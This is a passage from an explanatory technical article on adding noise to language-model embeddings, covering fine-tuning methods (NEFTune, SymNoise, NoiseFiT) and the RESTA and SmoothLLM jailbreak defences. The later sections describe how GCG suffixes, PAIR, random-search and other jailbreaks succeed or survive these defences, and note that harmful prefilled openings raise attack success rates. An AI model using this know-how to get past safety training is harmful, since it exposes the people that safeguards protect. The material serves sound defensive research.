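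Better evidence comes from comparing models that were all fine-tuned with noise. On Alpaca, different types and amounts of noise gave average answer lengths from 820 to 1,371 characters, yet win rates judged by ChatGPT stayed between 60.9% and 62.6%, and the longest answers scored lowest. On Evol-Instruct, the longest answers again scored lowest among the noisy models. So beyond about 800 characters, longer answers did not score higher. Much of the gain may still have come from moving away from very short answers, which would also explain why Alpaca, with the shortest answers, gained most.

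In a small human study, Jain and colleagues themselves compared answers to 140 AlpacaEval prompts from two Alpaca-tuned models, shown in random order. They preferred the NEFTune answer 88 times and the other answer 30 times, with 22 draws. Leaving out the draws, as AlpacaEval does, gives NEFTune a win rate of 74.6%. GPT-4's judgments of the same pairs gave 92.8%. The human result supports the claim that NEFTune's answers were better, but the judges had invented the method and could probably guess which answers came from it, since those were usually much longer. The gap between the two win rates also suggests that GPT-4 overestimates the improvement.

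### Uniform, Gaussian and paired noise

Jain and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise and found that uniform noise did slightly better. With ChatGPT as the judge, uniform noise led by 1.6 points on Alpaca, 2.5 on Evol-Instruct and 1.9 on OpenPlatypus. They did not explain the difference, and the comparison was unfair. At the same α, the Gaussian noise was √3, or about 1.7, times as long, because a standard normal number has a variance of 1 and a uniform number between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3.

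Yadav corrected for this by dividing the Gaussian noise by √3, after which Gaussian and uniform noise performed alike and produced answers of nearly the same length. On Alpaca, answers were 1,062 characters long with uniform noise, 1,073 with corrected Gaussian noise, and 1,371 with uncorrected Gaussian noise.

The original two-point lead for one type of noise could easily be chance. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 62% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone, and retraining the model with different random seeds would add to that. People fine-tuning a model don't need to worry much about whether the noise is uniform or Gaussian.

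Yadav proposes a different kind of noise, SymNoise. Its noise vector has random entries of −1 or 1, rescaled to give the vector the same length as NEFTune's noise. The algorithm makes two copies of every training example, adds the noise vector to one and subtracts it from the other, and trains on both. SymNoise's average win rate was 75.33%, compared with 72.80% for NEFTune, and it was higher on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 4.4 points. Multiple-choice scores again changed little, except that one LLaMA-1 model gained 2.3 points on ARC.

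Yadav's explanation is that the pairing regulates curvature more strictly, because it pushes the model to give the same output on opposite sides of each input. The Taylor expansion gives some reason to doubt this. For a noise vector ε, the average loss of the two copies is

½[L(x + ε) + L(x − ε)] ≈ L(x) + ½ εᵀHε

When noise is added in opposite pairs, +ε and −ε, the slope term gᵀε cancels exactly in every pair, whereas with ordinary noise it cancels only on average over many draws. Pairing leaves the expected curvature penalty unchanged but makes the training signal less erratic, which could well help in a short fine-tuning run.

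SymNoise also processes every example twice per step, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computation. Jain and colleagues found that NEFTune's scores level off with more passes over the data, which suggests that more training alone would not produce this advantage. With ChatGPT as the judge, a version using one copy of each example and the same kind of ±1 noise scored 61.3% on Alpaca, against 64.9% with two copies. That supports using two copies but doesn't show that their noise needs to be opposite. Training on two copies with independent noise would show whether it does.

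### NoiseFiT: noise inside the network

*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) describes NoiseFiT, a method that aims to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. NoiseFiT adds Gaussian noise to the hidden states, the vectors that pass between a model's layers, rather than to the token embeddings. It involves two design choices that NEFTune leaves out: where to add the noise, and whether to reward the model directly for ignoring it.

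The first choice uses a signal-to-noise ratio. The algorithm runs the same text through the model with and without noise. For each layer, it divides the average size of the clean activations by the average change the noise causes. A high ratio means the layer is stable. Training then adds noise to only a few layers, usually the three with the highest ratios or the three with the lowest.

The noise's standard deviation starts from a base value, usually 0.01 or 0.1, and grows with the typical spread of the hidden state's values and with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Coordinates with unusually large or small values receive less noise than those near the median.

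NoiseFiT's loss has three parts. The main loss gives equal weight to ordinary cross-entropy on the clean run and a term that penalises departures of the noisy run's predictions from the clean run's. A further consistency loss, with a weight of 0.1, penalises differences between the predictions of two noisy runs. NEFTune only trains the model to give the right answer despite the noise, while NoiseFiT also trains it to give the same probabilities each time, much like the regulariser of Haris and colleagues.

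Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 832 simple questions and answers generated by xAI's Grok 3, on subjects such as capitals, inventions and composers. They then tested the models on 208 similar questions, with five answers to each, and used Grok 3 as the judge. Higher scores mean fewer hallucinations.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning without noise | Noise of 0.1 in the three most stable layers | Range over all noisy settings |
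|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.4% | 28.8% | 36.6% | 30.2–36.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50.6% | 47.6% | 54.6% | 43.8–54.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6% | 54.0% | 55.8% | 52.4–55.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 66.4% | 68.2% | 65.6–70.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6% | 77.2% | 77.4% | 74.4–78.4% |

One setting beat plain fine-tuning on all five models, although for Mistral-7B the margin was only 0.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B scored higher with other settings, but picking the best setting after seeing the test results overstates the benefit. Only three of Mistral-7B's thirteen noisy settings beat plain fine-tuning. With 208 questions, the standard error of a score can be as high as three points, so only the gains for the two smallest models in the table, Qwen and Gemma, look substantial.

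The paper's significance tests don't isolate the effect of the noise. They compare each noisy model with the model before any fine-tuning, so a significant difference could come from the fine-tuning instead of the noise. The comparison with plain fine-tuning doesn't isolate it either, because the noisy models are also trained with a consistency loss, which may account for most of the difference.

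The benefits also varied by subject. For Mistral-7B, the setting with the best overall score raised accuracy on questions about famous athletes from 74.7% to 90.7%. On questions about animals, plain fine-tuning had cut accuracy from 63.5% to 34.1%, and the same setting raised it to only 38.8%.

### Does any of this show robustness?

The evaluations of NEFTune do not directly show that it makes models more robust, because AlpacaEval, the multiple-choice tests and the 208 factual questions all use unaltered prompts. A model can give better answers to ordinary prompts and remain just as sensitive to a typo or an adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues state that they did not rigorously evaluate NEFTune's effect on toxicity or on refusals of harmful requests. They also warn that their further fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-Chat may have weakened its ability to avoid toxic output.

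Noise could make refusals worse. If it keeps a model closer to its behaviour before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning is what teaches the model to refuse, then the model might learn to refuse less firmly. But a model that has learned to refuse despite noise might be harder to disrupt with a few odd tokens. It would take experiments on refusals to tell which effect is larger, since a high win rate on AlpacaEval doesn't show this.

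The closest test of whether Gaussian embedding noise helps a model handle rewording used an older type of model. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, Li, Gan and Liu (2020) fine-tuned UNITER, a model that answers questions about pictures. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the embeddings of the question's words in half of the training examples. They then tested the model on questions that people had rephrased and on other difficult test sets. They use "robustness" to mean good performance on such sets, not resistance to an attacker.

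| Test | No noise | Gaussian noise on words | Gaussian noise on image features | Learned noise on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions (accuracy) | 64.56% | 64.73% | 65.17% | 65.36% |
| Logical combinations of questions (accuracy) | 54.54% | 53.66% | 54.46% | 54.12% |
| Logical questions built by rules (accuracy) | 50.00% | 54.59% | 50.68% | 52.95% |
| Edited images (share of answers that flip; lower is better) | 8.47% | 8.46% | 8.45% | 7.99% |
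| Shifted distribution of answers (accuracy) | 47.29% | 46.59% | 47.29% | 47.09% |

Adding noise to the words improved accuracy on rephrased questions by a negligible 0.17 points. It improved results considerably on one of the two logic tests and worsened them on the other. Noise on the image features helped more with rephrased questions than word noise did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if word noise taught the model to ignore phrasing in particular.

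The last column shows results for noise from a small network that Li and colleagues trained to make UNITER fail. This noise did better than Gaussian noise on four of the five tests, but it was also much smaller. It had a length of 1, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 14 for an embedding with 768 coordinates. Smaller Gaussian noise might have done better. UNITER, a vision-and-language model from 2020, is also quite different from a modern chat model. The experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that noise makes a model robust, but it doesn't prove that noise can't.

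*RIFF* (2024), a study of rephrasing for fine-tuning on few examples, shows what a proper test would involve. It measured accuracy on eight paraphrases of each test input in six classification tasks. None of the three common fine-tuning methods it tested was robust to the paraphrases, and adding paraphrases to the training data made all three more robust.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, searched for the misspellings or word substitutions in task instructions that did the most damage to Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5. The undefended models lost an average of 17.4% of their accuracy to word substitutions and 7.7% to misspellings. The best defence reduced the loss by 59%. It used a model fine-tuned to repair instructions, which rewrote the instruction repeatedly until it stopped changing or the model had made five attempts.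 Giving the original model a few examples and asking it to repair the instruction reduced the loss by 42%.

Agrawal and colleagues compared defences against altered instructions but did not include embedding-noise tuning. The most similar method they tested trains the model to give an altered instruction the same internal representation as the original, and it reduced the loss by 34%. Like NoiseFiT's consistency loss, this method rewards stability directly, but it trains on real misspellings and substitutions. A noise-tuned model would have to do about as well on this kind of test to be worth using as a defence.

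### Training on noisy text instead

A typo changes the tokens, whereas NEFTune's noise was too small to change which token each embedding was closest to. Training with NEFTune therefore does not expose the model to the broken-up words that a typo produces. Adding noise to the text before tokenisation avoids this mismatch, and Tao and colleagues tested that approach in August 2026.

In one experiment, researchers continued training a group of language models on text with corrupted characters or words, updating only the upper layers. They then replaced 10% of the characters in a text at random and measured how far the models' next-token predictions moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and at most 0.69. The divergence fell from 0.30 to 0.17 after training, whether the training noise affected characters or words. The divergence caused by dropping words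 was already 0.17 before training and barely changed.

The training also improved accuracy on real tasks. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on noisy film reviews, adjusting about 0.5% of its parameters. Its accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones improved by 5% when a tenth of the characters were corrupted and by 19% when three tenths were. Its accuracy on clean reviews stayed the same. A smaller Qwen model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic improved by 13% when three tenths of the characters were corrupted, and rose from 67% to 68% on clean articles.

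NEFTune lacks this kind of evidence, which shows that accuracy improved on damaged inputs without falling on clean ones. However, Tao and colleagues tested only random damage, not paraphrases. The gains also varied between models, and the models' responses to character noise differed more after the training than before it.

Protection against one kind of noise does not always carry over to another. Tao and colleagues also trained two versions of BERT to represent whole sentences as vectors, one with character noise in half of its training pairs. With 10% of characters corrupted, that version kept 59% of its clean performance, against 52% for the other. But training on character noise helped only against character noise. To make the model robust to whole-word changes as well, they had to train on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors. There is therefore little reason to assume that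 small Gaussian shifts in the embeddings will prepare a model for misspelled or missing words.

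## How does noise at answering time block jailbreaks?

Noise at answering time can help if an attack is more fragile than the request it accompanies, even though it cannot make a finished model's weights more tolerant. GCG's suffixes are very fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its ASR on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. Without a working suffix, the prompt is a plainly harmful request, which the model has learned to refuse. Noise that breaks the suffix but leaves the request readable should therefore restore the refusal. RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation), which Hase and colleagues first presented at a workshop in December 2024, applies this idea to embeddings.

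### How RESTA writes an answer

1. Look up the embeddings of the whole prompt and make ten copies of them.
2. In each copy, add independent noise to the embeddings of the user's message. Each copy keeps the same noise from then on.
3. Run the model on all ten copies and take the most probable next token from each.
4. Pick the token that the most copies proposed. Append it, without noise, to every copy and to the original prompt.
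5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answer is 20 tokens long.
6. Drop the noisy copies and let the model finish the answer from the clean prompt and those 20 tokens.

Here is an invented example. The prompt is a harmful request with a suffix that makes the undefended model begin with "Sure".

| Round | Proposals from the ten copies | Token added to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I (6), Sure (3), The (1) | I |
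| 2 | cannot (7), can (2), understand (1) | cannot |
| 3 | help (6), assist (4) | help |

After the third round, all ten copies continue from "I cannot help", including the three that would have begun with "Sure". The suffix may still be partly working in those three, but they now have to continue a refusal.

The vote amplifies whatever tendency the noise creates. Suppose there are two possible opening tokens, one of which begins a refusal, and each copy independently has a 70% chance of producing that one. Refusal then gets at least six of the ten votes 85% of the time. If each copy's chance is 30%, refusal gets at least six votes only 5% of the time. The vote therefore makes things worse unless the noise makes a single copy more likely to refuse than not.

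RESTA picks the most common token, regardless of meaning. If four copies produce "Sure", three produce "I" and three produce "Sorry", RESTA picks "Sure", even though the other six were probably heading for a refusal. This matters less for models with stock refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", which share their first word.

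A single noisy copy would be a poor guide, because noise affects jailbreaks erratically. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed one coordinate of a token's embedding in small steps and recorded the answer at each step. Refusals and jailbroken answers alternated irregularly as the noise grew, until very strong noise produced gibberish. The researchers had expected weak noise to do nothing and moderate noise to produce refusals. Their noise was much more concentrated than RESTA's, but if RESTA's noise has similarly erratic effects, that is a good reason to use several draws.

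### Why the opening words matter so much

RESTA adds noise only while the model generates the first 20 tokens of its response. The model generates the rest from the original prompt, including the attacker's suffix, so the defense can work only if a model that has started to refuse usually keeps refusing.

Qi and colleagues tested this on models with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 instructions. When they forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the longer opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had never been taught to refuse, but in ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely then comply.

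Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained models' answers with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the ASR rose from near zero to over 50%. They also compared these models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed most in the first few tokens and much less later, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin. GCG's suffixes exploit this, and RESTA is designed to control the same few tokens.

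Hase and colleagues used 20 tokens and ten copies in all their experiments. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), earlier work found that refusals typically start within the first 20 tokens of an answer, so 20 seems a sensible choice. But the rates of 2.1% and 16.4% are above zero even though Qi and colleagues measured them without a suffix pushing the model towards compliance, so some answers will probably begin with a refusal and then comply after the noise stops.

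### Four shapes of noise

Hase and colleagues tested four ways of disturbing an embedding e. Each starts from a Gaussian vector z with noise level σ. The direction of the embedding, dir(e), is e divided by its length.

- **Isotropic noise** adds z itself.
- **Hard directional noise** adds z₁·dir(e), where z₁ is a single random number. It only lengthens or shortens the embedding.
- **Soft directional noise** multiplies each coordinate of z by the same coordinate of dir(e) before adding it, so coordinates that are large in the embedding receive more noise.
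- **Orthogonal noise** removes the part of z that lies along e and adds the rest.

For a two-dimensional embedding e = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If z = (0.5, −1.0), the results are:

| Noise shape | What it adds | Noised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | (0.5, −1.0) | (3.5, 3.0) |
| Hard directional | 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4) | (3.3, 4.4) |
| Soft directional | (0.5 × 0.6, −1.0 × 0.8) = (0.3, −0.8) | (3.3, 3.2) |
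| Orthogonal | (0.8, −0.6) | (3.8, 3.4) |

Isotropic and orthogonal noise are almost identical in thousands of dimensions, since orthogonal noise leaves out only one direction. Despite its name, soft directional noise turns the embedding much more than it stretches it, because it changes every coordinate by a different random proportion and these changes mostly cancel along the embedding's own direction.

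At the same σ, isotropic and orthogonal noise are larger than directional noise, because they add noise of scale σ to every coordinate, while the total length of directional noise is only about σ. On Vicuna, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.04 with isotropic or orthogonal noise reduced the ASR of GCG from nearly its undefended level to 0%. Hard directional noise needed σ between 0.2 and 1.2 for a similar effect, and soft directional noise needed 0.5 to 2.5.

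### What can a change of length do?

Hard directional noise affects Vicuna, which is surprising because the model rescales each vector before the first attention layer. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* describes Vicuna as a fine-tuned Llama 2, and Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the typical size of its coordinates. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that rescaling the input doesn't change the output. If the noise makes an embedding 30% longer, the normalised vector stays the same.

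The following explanation is an inference from the architecture, not something that Hase and colleagues measured. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, most language models compute

output = F(LNorm(input)) + input

at each step, where F is an attention or feed-forward layer. Normalisation applies only to the copy of the input that goes into F. The other copy skips F and keeps its changed length. In Llama models, information about word order enters inside the attention layers, as *LLaMA* (2023) describes, so nothing else is mixed into the embeddings before the first normalisation. The first attention layer therefore computes the same result as without noise, provided that the noise has not reversed any embedding. The model then adds this result to embeddings of the wrong length.

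For example, suppose an embedding has length 1 and the attention layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The sum lies at 45° to the embedding. If noise stretches the embedding to 1.5, the angle falls to 34°, and if noise shrinks it to 0.5, the angle rises to 63°. This change of direction reaches every later layer. So noise that changes only an embedding's length seems to alter how much the token's own identity counts relative to information from the surrounding text.

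Large noise can also reverse an embedding. If z₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than the embedding's length, the first attention layer receives the exact opposite of the original vector. The probability of this is 16% per token if σ equals the embedding's length and 2% if σ is half of it. If Vicuna's embeddings were as long as BERT's, at 1.29, σ = 1.0 would reverse about one token in ten. "Preserving the direction" would then be a poor description of the noise, and the reversals might explain some of the lost utility.

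### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on Vicuna-13B with jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection: 100 from GCG, 82 from PAIR and 100 from a random-search attack, which combines a handwritten template with a suffix that it improves by trying random changes. On Llama-2-7B-Chat they used only the random-search prompts, because the collection's GCG and PAIR prompts had success rates of just 3% and 0% against that model. They did not search for new prompts against RESTA.

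The table also includes SmoothLLM, a defence that changes characters instead of embeddings, and a version of RESTA with character noise.

| Model and attack | Defence | ASR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24% |
| | RESTA with character noise | 44% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| | RESTA, hard directional, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
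| | RESTA, hard directional, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| | RESTA with character noise | 63.4% | 46.1% | 32.3% |
| | RESTA, hard directional, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| | RESTA, hard directional, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Vicuna, random search | None | 96% | 61.5% | 47% |
| | SmoothLLM | 68% | 27.8% | 24% |
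| | RESTA with character noise | 73% | 41.5% | 29% |
| | RESTA, soft directional, σ = 1.5 | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama-2, random search | None | 69% | 51% | 38.3% |
| | SmoothLLM | 0% | – | – |
| | RESTA with character noise | 0% | 50.5% | 34.2% |
| | RESTA, orthogonal, σ = 0.05 | 0% | 48.9% | 36.8% |

RESTA nearly eliminated successful GCG attacks on Vicuna, but at σ = 1.0 the model followed only 27.5% of IFEval's instructions, down from 47%. That is a large drop for noise that affects only 20 tokens. Many instructions concern the form of the whole answer, so a bad opening can violate them regardless of what follows. Lowering σ to 0.8 raised the attack success rate by seven points, but it also raised the AlpacaEval score by seven points and the IFEval score by four.

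PAIR is harder to stop because its prompts mislead the model through their meaning, which RESTA is supposed to preserve, rather than through a fragile suffix. The template in the random-search attack may survive noise for the same reason. Even the strongest settings left ASRs of 30.4% and 44% for these two attacks, which is far too high to rely on RESTA alone.

The Llama-2 result is weak evidence for embedding noise in particular. SmoothLLM and the character-noise version also reached 0%, the latter after changing only 2% of the characters, so these prompts were easy to break with any kind of noise.

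These numbers come from different settings. Hard directional noise gave the best trade-off against PAIR, soft directional noise gave the best trade-off against random search, and the Llama-2 result comes from orthogonal noise. Hase and colleagues picked the settings after testing each one on the same attack prompts. A company that deploys RESTA has to choose one noise shape and one σ before it knows which attack is coming, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

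The measurements have two smaller problems. Answers to the attack prompts stopped at 150 tokens, so the ASR misses any answer that would have turned harmful later. The AlpacaEval reference answers also came from Vicuna-13B, so an undefended score near 50% would be expected. The actual score was 61.5%, presumably because the version or settings differed, so the drop from the undefended to the defended score is more informative than the scores themselves.

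### Is it the noise or the vote?

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, also makes several noisy copies of the prompt, but it adds the noise to the text itself. It can insert random characters, replace characters with random ones or overwrite a block of characters. The model writes a full answer to each copy, and a judge program labels each answer as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM then returns a random answer from the majority group. Because it votes on these labels and not on single words, a refusal that starts with "I cannot" and one that starts with "Sorry" count as the same vote.

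In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama-2 when it swapped characters in more than six copies of the prompt. With only two copies, it still reduced the ASR on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%. Against PAIR, it only roughly halved the ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) likewise concludes that character noise works well against suffixes and moderately against PAIR, but with a poor trade-off in utility.

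Hase and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with ten copies and 10% of characters swapped, and the AlpacaEval score fell by more than half. This test may be a little harsh on SmoothLLM, because Robey and colleagues consider its loss of utility manageable only when it changes 5% of the characters or fewer, and they found that overwriting blocks of characters did less damage than other kinds of noise. They also propose a variant that kept the undefended model's scores on an instruction-following test. As they describe it, the variant answers the original prompt unless every noisy copy is jailbroken. It is hard to see how this could work against a fragile suffix, which would fail on some of the noisy copies and so lead the variant to return the jailbroken answer to the original prompt.

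SmoothLLM differs from RESTA in its noise, its vote and the length of text it protects, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Hase and colleagues also ran an ablation that changes only the type of noise in RESTA. It disturbs characters instead of embeddings, but keeps the ten copies, the vote on each token and the 20-token limit. They tried three kinds of character noise at rates from 2% to 12% and reported that some settings were fairly competitive.

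On Vicuna, embedding noise was clearly better than character noise. Against GCG, character noise and hard directional embedding noise with σ = 0.8 both gave an IFEval score of 31.4%, but the ASR was 44% with character noise and 9% with embedding noise. Against PAIR and random search, at least one embedding setting beat character noise on ASR and both utility measures. The vote and the 20-token limit therefore cannot explain RESTA's advantage over character noise. Character noise probably does worse because it also breaks up ordinary words, which damages the request along with the suffix. On Llama-2, the two kinds of noise performed about equally.

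The ablation does not measure how much the vote helps. Comparing one copy with embedding noise to ten such copies would measure this. Varying the 20-token limit would also be useful, since a longer protected opening might stop more PAIR prompts or might only reduce utility further.

### The extra computing cost

For a 150-token answer, the undefended model computes 150 tokens. RESTA computes 10 × 20 tokens for the opening and 130 for the rest, a total of 330, or 2.2 times as many. For a 1,000-token answer, RESTA computes 1,180 tokens, an increase of 18%. SmoothLLM with ten copies always computes ten times as many tokens as the undefended model and then has to judge the answers.

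RESTA adds much more computation when prompts are long, because the model reads the user's message once for each noisy copy and once without noise. If a user pastes in a 5,000-token document and gets a 200-token answer, the model processes about 55,000 tokens instead of about 5,000. A server can run the ten copies in parallel, so users may not wait much longer, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

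### Later tests and newer models

Vicuna-13B v1.5 and Llama-2 both date from summer 2023, and Vicuna derives from Llama-2, so they are hardly independent tests. Lin and colleagues later used RESTA as a baseline for their own defence and added a somewhat newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also added two attacks. I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, along with special system tokens, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines many jailbreak strategies.

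| Qwen2.5-7B | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, GCG | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| ASR, PAIR | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| ASR, random search | 85% | 72% | 50% |
| ASR, I-FSJ | 91% | 60% | 38% |
| ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo | 60% | 53% | 49% |
| AlpacaEval | 68.7% | 17.2% | 59.6% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 31.3% | 57.0% |

RESTA again beat SmoothLLM on every measure and kept much more utility, but its protection was weaker than on Vicuna. It stopped fewer than a third of the PAIR jailbreaks and fewer than a fifth of those from AutoDAN-Turbo. These figures may understate what RESTA can do, because researchers have little incentive to tune a competing method carefully.

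Lin and colleagues also list results for Vicuna, but they probably copied RESTA's numbers from the original paper instead of replicating them. RESTA's ASRs for GCG, PAIR and random search match the original ones after rounding. The utility scores beside them are those of hard directional noise at σ = 1.0, although the random-search ASR came from soft directional noise.

Lin and colleagues replace the vote with a search. Their defence adds different noise to a few of the prompt's embeddings on each attempt, until the model refuses or the attempts run out. If the model refuses, the defence rejects the prompt. Otherwise the model answers the prompt without noise, so utility hardly changes. On Qwen2.5-7B this reduced the ASR to 4% or less for every attack except AutoDAN-Turbo, which still succeeded 29% of the time. The defence wrongly rejected at most 2% of harmless prompts across the three models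 tested. One drawback is that harmless prompts take the most compute, because the search ends early only when it finds a refusal.

The importance of the first 20 tokens may change if companies adopt new training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to avoid harmful text throughout its answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models. A model trained this way is more likely to stop a harmful answer after RESTA's noise ends, but it also needs RESTA less.

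Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so RESTA's 20 tokens would cover only about the first sentence of their thinking. In some models, that sentence can determine whether the model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave a request about identity theft to a small distilled model, one trained on the output of a larger model, and fixed the first sentence of its thinking. The model refused all 15 times when the sentence said that someone was asking how to commit the crime, but almost always complied when the sentence said that the model was trying to figure out how someone might do it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually over the chain of thought.

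Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts whose outcome depended on the chain of thought. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used a much broader set of prompts and found that the outcome is mostly settled earlier. In four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, they used the model's internal state at the first token of thinking to predict whether it would refuse. Given one prompt the model refused and one it complied with, the prediction ranked them correctly 84 to 95% of the time. This is encouraging for embedding noise, which acts while the model reads the prompt.

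But an early inclination to refuse does not always last. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with poor safety training, it drops sharply in the last few tokens of thinking, just before the answer. RESTA's noise would have stopped long before then, so for these models a defender would probably have to apply it again at the start of the final answer. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested this.

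## How is the noise level chosen?

The noise level must be chosen much more carefully when noise is added at inference than during training. On Alpaca, tripling NEFTune's noise scale changed the win rate by less than two points. On Vicuna, quadrupling the σ of RESTA's isotropic noise raised protection against GCG from almost none to complete, but also reduced utility. Some researchers scale the noise with the length of the text or the size of the embeddings. Others compare results across many levels or vary the level from input to input.

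### NEFTune's scaling with text length

NEFTune multiplies uniform random numbers between −1 and 1 by α/√(Ld), for a text of L tokens with d coordinates each. Such numbers have a standard deviation of 1/√3, so the noise level in each coordinate is

σ = α/√(3Ld)

For α = 5, L = 512 and d = 4,096, √(Ld) is about 1,448 and σ is about 0.002. The noise on one token is √d times as long as σ:

σ√d = α/√(3L)

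Here that is about 0.13. The dimension d cancels out, so a given α moves each token equally far in narrow and wide models, but shorter texts get more noise per token.

| Tokens in the text (α = 5, d = 4,096) | σ per coordinate | How far each token moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 0.29 |
| 512 | 0.0020 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.0010 | 0.06 |

Jain and colleagues took this rule from research on adversarial perturbations, but there is also an argument for using it with random noise. The curvature penalty is σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian H. Substituting NEFTune's σ gives (α²/6)·tr(H)/(Ld), which is α²/6 times the average second derivative, so the penalty does not grow just because a text has more coordinates.

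The drawback is that the same α disturbs each token more on datasets with shorter answers. Alpaca's answers average 270 characters, for example, and Evol-Instruct's 1,356. This seems not to have mattered much in practice. For LLaMA-2-7B, the best of the three α values was 5 on Alpaca and Evol-Instruct, 10 on ShareGPT and 15 on OpenPlatypus. For OPT-6.7B, an older model of similar size, it was 5 on OpenPlatypus and 15 on everything else. The scores at different α were often so close that chance probably determined which was best.

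The rule would be a poor choice for a defence at answering time because an attacker could halve the noise on each token by padding a request with filler to four times its length. RESTA avoids this by using the same σ for prompts of any length.

### Comparing σ across methods

Vicuna-13B has d = 5,120, so RESTA's isotropic range of 0.01 to 0.04 moves each token's embedding by about 0.7 to 2.9. That is 6 to 22 times as far as NEFTune moves it in a 512-token text with α = 5. The next table gives the corresponding distances for the noise ranges over which Hase and colleagues saw GCG's success rate collapse.

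| Noise | σ | Typical distance each token moves |
|---|---|---|
| NEFTune, α = 5, 512 tokens | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| NEFTune, α = 15, 512 tokens | 0.006 | 0.38 |
| RESTA, isotropic or orthogonal | 0.01–0.04 | 0.7–2.9 |
| RESTA, soft directional | 0.5–2.5 | 0.5–2.5 |
| RESTA, hard directional | 0.2–1.2 | 0.2–1.2 |

Directional noise needs a much larger σ because its typical length is only σ, whereas isotropic noise on a Vicuna embedding has a length of about 72σ. Soft directional noise stays this short even though it changes every coordinate, because dir(e) has length 1.

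After conversion, isotropic and soft directional noise need nearly the same distance, although their σ values differ by a factor of 50 or more. Hard directional noise needs less than half that distance. One possible reason is that isotropic noise spreads over thousands of directions, many of which hardly affect the model, while hard directional noise lies entirely along a direction that does affect it. Hase and colleagues did not test this explanation.

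### Noise relative to the embeddings

A distance of 2.9 could be a large or a small change, depending on the length of the embedding. If r is the length of the noise as a fraction of the embedding's length ‖e‖, then

σ = r‖e‖/√d

Given the embedding lengths Luisto measured, noise at 10% of an embedding's length requires a σ of about 0.005 in BERT, 0.014 in GPT-2 and 1.9 in T5. Using the T5 value in BERT would add noise 40 times as long as the embeddings. Hase and colleagues give a range of σ for Vicuna but not the length of its embeddings, so people using a different model can't work out a starting value from that range.

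Other researchers set r directly. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) studies learned vectors from which a language model can reconstruct a whole text in one step. The experimenters rescaled each noise vector to between 5% and 100% of the length of the vector it disturbed, then compared Gaussian, uniform, exponential and sinusoidal noise. Accuracy fell in much the same way for all four, even though exponential noise consists entirely of positive numbers and so has about half of its squared length along one fixed direction. For these vectors, the length of the noise seems to matter more than its type.

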